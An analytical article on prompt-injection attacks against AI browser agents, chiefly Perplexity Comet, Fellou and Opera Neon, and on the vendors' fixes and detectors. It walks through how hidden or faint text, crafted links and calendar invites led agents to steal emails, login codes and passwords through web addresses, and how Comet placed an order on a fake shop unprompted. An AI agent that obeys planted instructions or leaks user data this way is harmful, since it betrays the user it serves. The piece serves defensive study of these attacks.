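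Some of the disagreement came from one word in Brave's post. Willison quoted the post as saying that the browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's content when sending them "to the model". The post now says "to the backend", meaning the company's servers. That version is easier to defend because the browser knows which words the user typed, and ordinary code on the server can keep a separate copy of them. The company can then compare the agent's next action with the original request. The model may still follow instructions on the page, but this comparison gives the company a way to notice.

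Willison was right about what happens inside the model, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since taken the same position in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency warned that defenders might never fully mitigate the problem and encouraged them to focus on limiting the damage, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). Brave's other three proposals do more to limit the damage.

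One defence is to check each action against the user's request before the browser carries it out. Summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require opening Gmail, so even a crude check should have caught the attack on Comet. It would be much harder to protect a user who asked the agent to deal with the day's email. The agent would have a legitimate reason to open the inbox and send messages, so a malicious action could look like part of the task.

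Brave also wanted the agent to get the user's approval for actions that affect security or privacy. For example, it should always ask right before sending an email and never click past a warning about an insecure connection on its own. If Comet had shown users its reply and asked before posting it, they would have seen their own email address and a login code about to appear on a public page, and most would probably have refused. A vague warning like the ones Rehberger usually saw in Operator would have been easier to dismiss.

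The last proposal was to isolate agentic browsing so that a user could not start it by accident while doing something else. A summary feature without access to Gmail could not have read the code, regardless of the instructions in the comment. In the Hacker News discussion *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*, Sahib called this the most important of the four proposals. He acknowledged that the hard part was keeping an isolated agent useful. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a flight may well want it to use their airline account.

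Another participant pointed out that an isolated assistant could still leak data, for instance if its summary loaded an image from an address the attacker controlled. The remaining risk is much smaller, because an assistant that can access only a public Reddit thread has little to leak.

### Whether a partial defence is worth having

Several people in the same discussion thought Brave was relying too heavily on checks by a model. Sahib answered that the proposals were "necessary, not sufficient". He argued that a measure that stopped 90 per cent of the easy attacks was worth having, as long as it was not the only one.

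The best reply to him was that attackers don't choose payloads at random. They can keep trying until one gets past the model's check, then put it in front of every user of the same browser, so a low failure rate doesn't mean that few users will be harmed. This is a good reason not to depend on the model alone. The check is still useful because it makes attacks harder, and the browser can combine it with limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

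Willison strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. He did consider one defence credible, a Google DeepMind design called CaMeL. It has a model write a plan from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence it, and uses ordinary code to control where data may go. A plan for summarising a Reddit thread would contain no step for opening Gmail, and a comment in the thread could not add one. However, a browsing agent often has to read a page before it can decide what to do next, which makes it hard to settle the plan in advance. Sahib confirmed that Brave knew about the CaMeL paper.

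### What Brave built

Willison also suggested that Brave was somewhat open to the same criticism, since it planned to sell the same kind of product. Brave's own agent is therefore a fair test of the company's advice.

Brave began testing the agent in December 2025, in the experimental version of its browser, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). The agent closely followed Brave's proposal on isolation. According to Brave's *AI browsing now available for early testing in Brave*, it runs in a separate profile that does not share cookies or logins with the user's normal browsing, and the user has to start it deliberately. The attack on Comet would not have had access to an open Gmail account there, but much of that protection would disappear if the user logged in to Gmail inside the agent's profile.

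Brave also added a second model that compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. This model does not receive the page, so a hidden comment cannot reach it directly. Brave admits that an attacker could still reach it indirectly by using the page to influence the first model's output. In a post on Chrome's security, Google announced a similar checker for the browser and limits on which sites its agent can interact with.

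In August, Brave said that sending an email should always require the user's approval. Its later announcement instead describes warnings for actions that the second model flags as risky, because frequent prompts teach people to ignore them. That concern is sensible, but if an attacker gets past the second model, the user may see no warning. Because the check and the warning can fail together, the separate profile is the most dependable part of the design.

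By May 2026, Brave had made the agent available for early testing in every version of its browser, but users still had to turn it on in the experimental settings. Brave told them that its safeguards did not eliminate prompt injection, and offered double its usual bounty for flaws in the feature. Sahib has since claimed in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but he does not specify which ones.

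## Perplexity Comet: faint text in screenshots

On 21 October 2025, two months after publishing the Reddit attack, Brave disclosed another way to hijack Comet. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin found that the assistant would act on words in the screenshot that the user could barely see. Perplexity's earlier attempts to fix the Reddit attack did not stop this one. Brave's post also covered Fellou, a browser that followed visible instructions.

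### A question about a yellow wall

Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack in four steps. The attacker puts faint text in an image, the user takes a screenshot of the page, the text reaches the model, and the model uses the browser's tools as the attacker wants.

In Brave's demonstration, as Willison describes it, the page showed a yellow wall with weathered wooden shutters, above the words "Transformed Perception 2025". The user sent Comet a screenshot and asked who the author was. Comet then followed the hidden instructions to open the user's Perplexity account page, find the user's email address, and visit an outside site with the email address in the URL.

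That last visit was enough to exfiltrate the data. When a browser requests a page, the server receives the full web address, including anything the agent added to the end. The attacker could therefore read the email address in the server's records without the agent filling in a form or posting a reply.

The Reddit attack also began at the Perplexity account page, but it went on to collect a login code from Gmail. The screenshot demonstration did less damage because it stole only an email address, which is not enough to get into an account. The user had to be logged in to Perplexity, but not to Gmail or Reddit. The attacker needed a server to receive the address, as Rehberger did in his attack on Operator, but other Reddit users could not see the stolen data.

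The attack was easier to notice in Comet's own window. According to Willison, the assistant's panel showed Perplexity addresses and steps involving an email address, alongside the search for the author. A user who read the panel closely might have become suspicious, though perhaps not before the agent had finished.

### What Brave showed and what it inferred

Brave could see the screenshot that went into Comet and the actions that came out, but not the processing in between. The optical character recognition (OCR) step that Chaikin and Sahib suspected was therefore a guess. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* made that clear, but PPC Land reported it as fact.

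Comet may not have needed OCR. Many models that accept images can read the words in them directly, and Perplexity could have been sending screenshots straight to one of these models. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested several models by adding short instructions to a picture of a tiger and asking what the image showed. All the models recognised the words, but only the larger ones followed the instructions correctly.

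If Comet uses OCR to extract text from screenshots, Perplexity could check that text for malicious instructions before it reaches the model. If the model reads the image itself, there is no extracted text to check, so Perplexity would have to examine the image or restrict what the agent does afterwards.

Brave's claim that Comet did not distinguish this text from the user's question is also an inference, because a model can follow instructions in text even when the harness has marked that text as untrusted.

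Brave's Chaikin and Sahib describe the text inconsistently, as hard to see, nearly invisible and imperceptible. They do not mention testing it on viewers, so "hard to see" is the safest description.

### How faint pale blue on yellow can be

Brave described the colours as faint light blue on yellow but did not give their exact values. The contrast ratio that web designers use for accessibility gives a rough idea of how faint such a pair can be. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines it as:

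(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance, or brightness, of the lighter colour, and L2 is the luminance of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the added 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. The ratio is 1 when the two colours are equally bright and 21 for black on white.

Computers usually store a colour as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. W3C's *Technique G18* explains how to convert each value to a linear scale from 0 to 1 and then combine them:

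L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

The colours below are an illustration and are not taken from Brave's image.

| | Stored values (red, green, blue) | Linear values | Relative luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale blue letters | 173, 216, 230 | 0.418, 0.687, 0.791 | 0.637 |
| Yellow background | 255, 255, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.928 |

Yellow is the lighter colour, so the contrast ratio is (0.928 + 0.05) / (0.637 + 0.05), or about 1.42. The accessibility minimum for normal-sized text is 4.5. To reach that on this yellow, the text would need a luminance of about 0.167, roughly a quarter of the pale blue's.

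W3C set the minimum by taking a ratio of 3, which older standards recommended for people with normal vision, and multiplying it by 1.5 to cover the loss of contrast sensitivity that comes with moderately poor vision. The pale blue falls well short of even the ratio of 3.

Text with a contrast ratio of 1.42 can still be visible. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, gives almost the same ratio, 1.4, for pure green on white, which is unpleasant to read but easy to notice. The formula measures brightness and largely ignores hue, which differs greatly between blue and yellow. Most people would probably spot large pale blue letters on a plain yellow background. They could more easily miss small letters on a photographed wall, and an attacker could also choose more similar colours.

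Software may be able to pick out the same letters much more easily than people can. At the edge of each letter in this example, the stored blue value jumps from 0 to 230, out of a maximum of 255. The luminance formula gives blue a weight of only 7 per cent because blue adds little to the brightness people perceive, but a program that reads the stored values doesn't have to apply that weighting.

### Why filtering the page's text does not help

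A text filter examines the words that the harness extracts from a page's code, so it can remove comments, transparent passages and white text on a white background. For a photograph, though, the code usually contains only the location of the image file and perhaps a short description for screen readers. The payload is in the image's pixels, so the filter has nothing to remove. The harness could leave the image out, but then the assistant couldn't answer questions about it.

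Filtering can also fail when the faint letters are ordinary page text. A filter could compare the colour of the letters with the background and delete the passage, but only from the text that the harness sends to the model. The screenshot would still contain the faint letters because it shows the page as the browser drew it. The vendor would have to remove them from the page itself before the user took the screenshot.

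Chaikin and Sahib were therefore right that screenshots get around text-based filtering. They do not say whether Comet had such a filter when they tested it, so their result doesn't show whether the attack got past a defence or met none.

Researchers at Perplexity and two universities have since trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, to flag injected instructions in full-page screenshots (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *BrowseSafe++*, 2026). Perplexity's earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, had no screenshots. The researchers also tested four general-purpose models on the screenshots. The test used equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so readers can calculate the share of attacks caught from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates.

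| Detector | Attacked screenshots caught | Clean screenshots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

A model that detects attacks well in text may do badly with images. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90 per cent of the attacks when it read the accessibility tree, but only 25 per cent from screenshots. It also raised far more false alarms on the text. BrowseSafe-Guard did much better than the general-purpose models, but a browser that used it to block questions would still refuse about one in 16 harmless screenshots.

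These figures probably have little relevance to Brave's attack. Chen and colleagues kept a page only if the injected words appeared in its code, both text versions and the screenshot. They therefore excluded payloads that exist only in an image, which a text filter can't detect.

Limits on the agent's actions do not depend on detecting the hidden text. Two of Brave's August proposals would have helped here. Isolated browsing would have kept Comet away from the logged-in account page, and a check of each action could have stopped the visit, since finding out who made a picture does not require opening the user's Perplexity account. The check would have had to block Comet at that step, because the later visit to an unfamiliar site could easily pass for research about the picture's author.

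### The screenshot as a trigger

In the Reddit attack, the user triggered the payload by asking for a summary, and Comet could pick up a comment the user had never scrolled to. The screenshot attack required the user to capture the part of the page containing the faint words and then ask about it. This narrows the exposure considerably, because many people will rarely use the screenshot feature, and those who do may capture a different part of the page.

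An attacker could make the attack more likely to work by hiding the text in an image people are likely to ask about, such as an artwork, a chart or a map. The attacker might not need to own the page, since many sites let strangers upload pictures. But a site that shrinks or compresses its images could blur the letters until the model can't read them. Brave does not report trying the attack through an upload to someone else's site.

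Caution protects users less against this attack than against hidden Reddit comments. Someone worried about hidden comments could avoid summaries and ask only about things they had looked at themselves. In the screenshot attack, the user has looked at the picture and chosen to send it, but can still miss the faint text.

Brave describes the attack only with screenshots that the user took. Comet can also take its own screenshots while the agent is working, and the attack might work on those too. If it does, the exposure is wider, because sending the agent to a malicious page would be enough to trigger the attack.

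### The report to Perplexity

Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, sent notice of publication on 2 October, and published on 21 October. Brave's timeline for this flaw records no acknowledgement or fix, unlike its timeline for the Reddit attack.

Willison noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether Perplexity had done anything about the flaw. Dwyer's statement that Perplexity had fixed a flaw refers to the one disclosed in August, and neither PPC Land nor Search Engine Journal reports a reply to the October finding. The passage PPC Land quotes from the security team's 22 October post is about prompt injection in general. Perplexity may have fixed the October flaw without announcing it, but Brave did not publish a retest that would show whether it had.

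Brave also left out the success rate, the number of attempts, the version of the model and the size of the letters. The choice of model could matter a great deal. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that lowering the contrast of injected text cut the attack success rate from 47 per cent to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of at most 10 per cent for text blended into an image so that people could not see it. Comet might have obeyed Brave's faint text nearly every time or only occasionally. Perplexity could also change the model on its servers without updating the browser, so someone who repeated the attack later and failed would not know whether the company had fixed the flaw or switched to a model that was worse at reading faint text.

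## Comet's other disclosed flaws and Perplexity's responses

Before Brave extracted private data from Comet, Trail of Bits had used five exploits to steal Gmail messages through the browser in an April 2025 audit. One exploit used a page that imitated a captcha, the test that websites use to keep out bots. Whether another exploit worked depended on small details of wording that the testers had not expected to matter. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Comet launched in July, and in August another security company hijacked it with a different fake captcha.

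### Guardio's fake shop, bank email and captcha

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three tests of Comet from August 2025, only one of which used hidden text. For the first, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. The test began with the user already on the site, which someone might reach through a misleading advert. The user told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and placed the order without asking for confirmation.

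Guardio ran this test several times. Comet gave a card number to a fake shop in at least one run, but in others it refused, apparently because the site looked suspicious, or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended in a purchase.

In the second test, Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as a Wells Fargo investment manager. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet, which was handling the user's inbox, listed the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking it. It then prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. Google's Safe Browsing, which warns Comet users about known dangerous sites, flagged neither this page nor the shop.

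Both of these tests used ordinary scams aimed at people. The shop and the email contained no instructions for an agent, so neither test involved prompt injection, and a detector of injected commands would have found nothing. A check of each action against the user's request would probably have approved the purchase, since the user had asked for a watch. A confirmation prompt showing the shop's address would have been more useful.

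Guardio calls the third test PromptFix. A message supposedly from a doctor's office linked to blood test results, and the user asked Comet to deal with it. The linked page showed a captcha, which Comet should leave to the user. The page's styling hid text from people but not from Comet, and this text led Comet to click a button that downloaded a harmless file. The demonstration ended there. Claude had opened Rehberger's program, but Guardio does not report that Comet opened this file. Guardio also wrote that the same technique could make an agent send emails or share cloud files, but did not demonstrate either.

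iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes Guardio as a consumer security vendor. The protections that Guardio recommends for AI browsers, such as phishing detection and checks on a site's reputation, are close to what it sells, and its post remarks that its own detection engine eats such scams "for breakfast". This is a reason to discount its forecast of scams that break one model and then reach millions of people. It matters less for the shop test, which anyone with a copy of Comet could have repeated.

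### CometJacking: instructions in a link

On 27 August 2025, a week after Brave published the Reddit attack, LayerX, a company that sells browser security, told Perplexity about an attack it named CometJacking, which needed no malicious page. A link can open a conversation with Perplexity's assistant and include the user's question in the web address. LayerX put its own instructions there, and when the user clicked the link, Comet carried them out as if the user had asked.

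The link also made the assistant consult its memory of earlier work, along with any services the user had connected, such as Gmail and Google Calendar. In one test, Comet copied the messages in a connected email account and sent them to LayerX's server. In another, it collected the user's calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX easily got the data past it.

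LayerX said the assistant's memory also held credentials and passwords, though its tests extracted only emails and calendar entries. LayerX did not give a success rate.

This attack put its instructions in the link's address instead of hiding them on a page. A user could in principle have read them there, although few people read a long address before clicking. More importantly, Comet passed the instructions to the model as the user's own request, so Brave's earlier advice to keep the user's words separate from the page's content would not have helped. This flaw should be easier to repair than most prompt injections, because Perplexity could have the link fill in the question and then wait for the user to press return.

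Olejnik describes the same kind of link attack on Comet that LayerX reported. He also steered the assistant through shared documents, using invisible text, low-contrast text and the written descriptions attached to images. A shared document brings the payload to the user through a colleague they trust. Comet displayed the attacker's message and then continued with a normal-looking answer, which made the manipulation harder to notice.

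### Later disclosures

LayerX published its findings on 4 October, according to the copy of Gispan's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (2025) on the website of Akamai, which has since bought LayerX. Two days later, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could make Comet show its user phishing links. The assistant presents the links as its own, so it does not need to steal anything itself.

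One later flaw was a conventional software bug. The researcher sudi explains in *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet* that the extension behind Comet's assistant accepted messages from every site under perplexity.ai. An attacker who could run a script on any of those sites could reach the extension and use it to run scripts on other websites the user visited. The attack required one click from the victim and no prompt injection. Perplexity could permanently fix a bug like this by correcting the code.

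Zenity Labs demonstrated the two most damaging attacks and reported them to Perplexity in October and November 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) covered their publication in March. Both attacks started from a calendar invitation. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the invitation began with ordinary meeting details, and the instructions came after many blank lines, where a user could still read them by scrolling down.

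In the first attack, Comet looked through folders on the user's computer, opened files and sent their contents to an outside server by adding them to a web address, as in Brave's screenshot attack. Meanwhile, it gave the user the answer they had asked for.

Zenity Labs' second attack targeted 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. Its browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the user in to the web version of their vault. Comet could therefore open the vault, display the saved passwords and send them to the attacker. In a more severe version, Comet also changed the account's password and collected the details an attacker would need to take over the account. Brave's August demonstration had not shown Comet extracting saved passwords.

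According to Help Net Security, the file attack ran when the user asked Comet to do something routine, such as accepting the invitation. This trigger was much like the request for a summary in the Reddit attack. Zenity Labs nevertheless called the attack "zero-click", and the same Help Net Security article repeated that it required no user interaction, which is misleading. Unlike in the Reddit attack, the attacker could choose the victim, because an invitation goes to a particular person.

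Guardio also returned to Comet. It had found that the browser's network traffic revealed how the agent interpreted a page and decided what was safe to click, and used this information to improve a scam page automatically. According to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*, tricking Comet took under four minutes. This was an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the target and its defences behave. Guardio had predicted in August that scammers would train their pages against the victim's AI in this way.

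### Perplexity's replies

Perplexity's replies to these reports varied a great deal.

| Flaw | When Perplexity received the report | Its recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail theft in the audit | April 2025 | Said it closed the gaps before launch |
| Reddit attack | 25 July 2025 | Acknowledged it and introduced an incomplete fix within two days |
| CometJacking | 27 August 2025 | Found no security impact and marked it "Not Applicable" |
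| Faint text in screenshots | 1 October 2025 | None in Brave's timeline |
| Hidden prompts and phishing links | By early October 2025 | Reassessed the flaw and raised its classification |
| Calendar invitations | October and November 2025 | Barred the agent from local files before publication |

Perplexity's reply to LayerX is the hardest to defend. If a single click could send a stranger the contents of someone's email account, the flaw had a security impact. LayerX summarised the reply without publishing it, so Perplexity's reasoning is unknown. The company may have regarded a link that starts a conversation as an intended feature, or its reviewers may have been unable to reproduce the theft.

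ActiveFence's experience suggests that Perplexity sometimes underrated reports at first but was willing to correct itself. Opera also closed a valid report from Brave as not applicable before reversing its decision. The people who first review such reports may be used to looking for faulty code, but in a prompt injection the code often works as designed.

The local-file fix was Perplexity's best response because an attacker can't get around it by rewording the payload. TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* quotes Zenity Labs' explanation that users could still open files on their own computers through the browser but the agent could not, "no matter the prompt or the situation". The fix covers only local files, and Perplexity couldn't bar the agent from every website that holds something valuable without making it useless. The Decoder reports that some protections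 against the calendar attacks still depended on users changing their settings.

Perplexity can reasonably defend its record. It paid for an audit before launch, and the auditors were able to publish embarrassing results. It mostly acted quickly on Brave's first report, and in October it publicly described prompt injection as unsolved. None of the researchers reported that an attacker had stolen data from a real Comet user. The thefts they described were their own demonstrations, and Guardio used a harmless file. The lack of known victims is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because a hijacked agent's requests appear to come from the user and a theft might leave little trace.

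According to PPC Land, Perplexity published no roadmap showing which flaws it had fixed and which problems in Comet's design remained.

### How BrowseSafe checks a page

Perplexity described Comet's defences in October and November 2025. Evoke Security (2025) summarises two of them, under which Comet was to ask for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and to notify the user when it detected something suspicious. Asking for confirmation before orders would have addressed Guardio's fake shop if the request appeared every time.

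Perplexity then released BrowseSafe, a detector that scans content before the agent uses it. In the design described in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz, Polley and colleagues, 2025), developers first mark every tool that could return untrusted content, including tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar entries and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, the system sends the detector the raw result rather than a model-written summary, which an attacker's text could already have influenced.

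The detector is a language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to identify text that contains an injection. It splits long pages into pieces and checks them in parallel while the main model plans its next step, so the user barely notices a delay. If it flags any piece, the system blocks the whole page.

This rule makes it harder for an attacker to bury a payload in a long thread, but it also multiplies false alarms. If each piece of a harmless page has a probability *p* of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, a page with *n* pieces sets one off with probability

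1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1 per cent per piece, a page in five pieces would set off a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time.

When the detector flags a page, the system replaces it with a short notice to the agent about what happened. The notice omits the payload's details because the agent might otherwise follow its instructions while trying to explain them to the user. BrowseSafe can also send borderline cases to a slower and more capable model.

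The detector could have caught the Reddit comment, the text in Guardio's captcha and the calendar invitations. It did not examine images, so it offered no protection against Brave's screenshot attack. Scanning pages also does not stop instructions that arrive as the user's own question, as in CometJacking, and Guardio's fake shop contained no injection to detect.

### What Perplexity tested and what it found

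Zhang and colleagues built a set of 14,719 pages, using text from real websites and layouts based on what Perplexity's agent had read in use. They generated attacks and inserted them into some of the pages, in both hidden elements and visible text. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to stop a detector from treating anything hidden as malicious. They used 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing.

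BrowseSafe caught 84.1 per cent of the attacks in the test, and 97.8 per cent of its warnings were correct. The Decoder reported a detection rate of 91 per cent, which appears to come from a score that also counts harmless pages correctly left unflagged. Zhang and colleagues set the detector to flag about 1 per cent of harmless pages, though their published scores imply a figure closer to 2 per cent.

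BrowseSafe scored 0.904 on F1, the paper's main measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one second. The comparison favours BrowseSafe because it was the only model trained on attacks from the same collection as the test attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would do as well or better with the same training.

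They also tested the detector on kinds of examples left out of its training. Its F1 score rose slightly, to 0.935, on new websites, but fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 on new placements. The drop on new placements is the most worrying result in the paper because an attacker can choose a new placement fairly easily.

Averaged over more than 20 models, detection was better for payloads in comments and other parts of the code that browsers don't display than for payloads in a page's visible text. Hiding an instruction from people seems to make it easier for software to detect, at least when the software reads the code. If detectors improve, attackers will have a reason to write visible text that blends in with the rest of the page.

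### Outside checks and the newer detector

Perplexity released both the detector and its test set, which let outsiders examine them. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) of Lasso, which sells protection for AI systems, tested the detector that December. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, they report that 36 per cent of their attacks got past it, mostly because it handled disguised text badly.

That figure is more than double the share of attacks BrowseSafe missed in Perplexity's own test, but the two aren't directly comparable. Perplexity measured a fixed mixture of attacks, while Dror and colleagues selected disguises to see what would work. They also tested the detector alone and counted every miss as a successful hack. In Comet, the model might not have followed the instructions, or a confirmation prompt might have stopped the action.

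They were unfair to conclude that Perplexity believed a single model could replace a full security system. The company called BrowseSafe "one layer in a broader defence approach", as TechDefused reports. But Perplexity had also told developers there was "no need to build safety rails from scratch", which a developer could easily have taken to mean that the detector was enough.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for the newer BrowseSafe-Guard. Most of their test used injections that Perplexity's agent had encountered on real websites. The detection rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates they report.

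| Form in which the detector receives the page | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full markup | 98% | 1% |
| Lightly formatted text | 94% | 7% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 6% |

These results are much better than the 2025 detector's, but they come from a different set of pages. Perplexity's own researchers and their university colleagues produced them, again training and testing the detector on pages from one collection.

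False alarms matter more on the open web than in a test where half the pages contain attacks. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection and the agent reads 100,000 pages. A detector with the 2025 version's catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch 84 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 harmless pages, so only about one warning in 13 would be genuine.

According to Perplexity's own records, the classifier in its live browser agent flagged about 603,000 pages between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues used three large models to run a stricter check on these pages and on others picked out by simple keyword rules. The models confirmed 58,036 pages from the combined set, so at most about one in ten of the classifier's flags was right by that standard. The flags may not all have interrupted users, since Perplexity may have sent doubtful pages for a second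 check first.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker can keep trying. They gave seven agents, each built on a different model, 1,024 tasks on pages with injections. The original injections succeeded in at most 4 per cent of tasks against any agent. With up to 64 attempts and feedback after each failure, success rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95 per cent against Kimi K2. The tests did not cover Comet with all its protections, but they suggest that the injections now found on websites understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Perplexity deserves some credit for publishing the results.

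### Comet in late 2026

Comet was still on the market in late 2026, and researchers were still finding ways to manipulate it. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists it among the browsers LayerX tested that June. On 22 September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in five products, including Comet. That attack starts from an extension in the user's browser, so a detector that scans web pages would not check where it originates.

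Of the earlier flaws, the one that gave access to local files has the clearest public fix. Neither LayerX's report on CometJacking nor Brave's report on the screenshot attack mentions a fix.

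## Fellou and Opera Neon: visible and invisible text on the attacker's own page

Brave also hijacked two smaller AI browsers in 2025, Fellou, made by ASI X, and Opera Neon, made by the Norwegian company Opera. In both attacks, instructions on a page the attacker owned made the agent leave that page and fetch the user's private data. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones, while Neon followed text that its user couldn't see.

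### Fellou: opening the page was enough

To attack Fellou, Chaikin and Sahib put visible instructions on a web page and asked the browser's assistant to open it, without asking for a summary. To their surprise, this was enough to make Fellou send the page's contents to the model, and the text on the page could then override the user's request.

According to Willison, Fellou's panel first displayed a plan to open the page and do nothing else. Once the page had loaded, the panel displayed a note that the page contained important instructions, followed by two new steps: read the title of the latest email in Gmail, then open an address on another site with the title attached. The model then went straight to Gmail. As in the screenshot attack on Comet, the web address would carry the stolen data to the attacker's server.

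The instructions were worded for an assistant that had been asked to summarise the page. Fellou followed them even though nobody had asked it for a summary.

The Fellou attack stole only the subject line of one email, though some services put login codes there. The bigger concern is how little the user had to do. In the Reddit attack on Comet, the user had to ask for a summary, and in the screenshot attack, the user had to capture the right part of a page. A Fellou user only had to ask the assistant to go to the attacker's site. Brave does not say whether typing the address by hand would have had the same effect. If Fellou also sent its model the pages that its agent chose to open during a longer task, the user would not have had to name the attacker's site.

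Like Rehberger's attacks, this one relied on the user not reading the visible text in time. Fellou's panel also showed what the agent was about to do, but the user would have had to notice and stop the agent within a few steps.

Visible text is easier to place than hidden text. Making words transparent normally requires control over the page's styling, which most sites don't give to commenters, but anyone who can comment can post a plain sentence. Brave tested Fellou on a page Brave controlled, so it did not show that the attack would have worked from a comment or a product review, but nothing in the method seems to require owning the site.

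Brave doesn't explain Fellou's partial resistance to hidden text. Fellou may have removed text it doesn't display, or its model may have treated the hidden text as suspicious. Neither is much protection, because an attacker whose hidden text fails can make it visible.

In October 2025, the technology news site The Register tested Fellou, Atlas and Comet on a page containing plain instructions. Only Fellou followed them. This supports Brave's finding that Fellou was unusually likely to follow instructions in visible text, but a single page is weak evidence of how safe the other two were. LayerX later used a page posing as a puzzle game to get all three browsers to copy login details from a GitHub repository, an attack Mascellino reported in June 2026.

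### No recorded reply from Fellou

Fellou had 62 days to respond between Brave's report on 20 August 2025 and publication on 21 October, but Brave's timeline lists no events in that period.

Brave's timeline records no reply from Fellou, though Brave may have left out some correspondence. LayerX reported a separate flaw to Fellou on 30 October, nine days after Brave went public, and lists the outcome as "No response". The two teams contacted Fellou within about ten weeks of each other. Fellou may have changed its browser without telling them, but neither team has published a retest of its attack.

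### Opera Neon: a summary of a page with transparent text

Opera released Neon on 30 September 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon*, a profile in an independent catalogue of AI agents. At first, only a limited number of Early Access subscribers could use it. Brave reported its attack on Neon two weeks after the release.

The attacker's page contained instructions in an element with zero opacity. When the user asked Neon to summarise or analyse the page, Neon processed its entire code, including the transparent element, according to Chaikin and Sahib. The agent then went to the user's Opera account page, found the email address and sent it to the attacker's server. Apart from the placement of the text, these steps closely resembled the opening of the Reddit attack on Comet.

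Neon was not undefended. In a post earlier that month, Opera (2025) had described several protections, and it is worth asking why they didn't stop this:

- Neon analysed prompts for signs of malice. Opera had said that this could not reduce the risk to zero, and in Brave's demonstration the payload got through.
- Neon kept each job in a self-contained workspace called a Task, which could not read other open Tasks. The agent did not need to read another Task, because it could open the account page itself.
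- Neon generally paused for the user before steps such as completing a purchase or downloading a file. Reading an account page and visiting a web address are neither.
- Neon barred its agent from high-risk pages such as banking sites. The Opera account page was evidently not among them.

AI Agent Index adds that users had to approve a plan before Neon's agent started work. Brave doesn't mention whether Neon showed one when Brave tested it. A plan made before the agent has read the page can't include steps that the page adds later, so approving it would have been little help.

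Opera's blocklist weakens one of Brave's claims. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that the same attack could take credit card details from a user logged in to their bank, but the agent could not have opened the bank's site if the list covered it. The claim is more plausible for the many shops and email accounts that hold similar information.

### Brave's account and Opera's

Opera published its account on 23 October, and Chaikin and Sahib published theirs on 31 October. The two accounts largely agree on dates, but Opera's includes times and gives a different explanation for the closed report.

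| October 2025 | Brave's account | Opera's account (times in UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | Brave reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes | The report arrived at 21:50 and gave 21 October as the planned publication date |
| 17th | Opera closed it as "Not Applicable" | "The system" rejected it as a placeholder (no date given) |
| 20th | Opera said it had dismissed the report by accident and asked Brave to wait | Staff found the report at about 11:30, contacted Brave at 16:30 and had a fix live by 22:17 |
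| 21st | Opera confirmed the fix, and Brave's retest supported it | Brave confirmed at 03:29 that its demonstration no longer worked |

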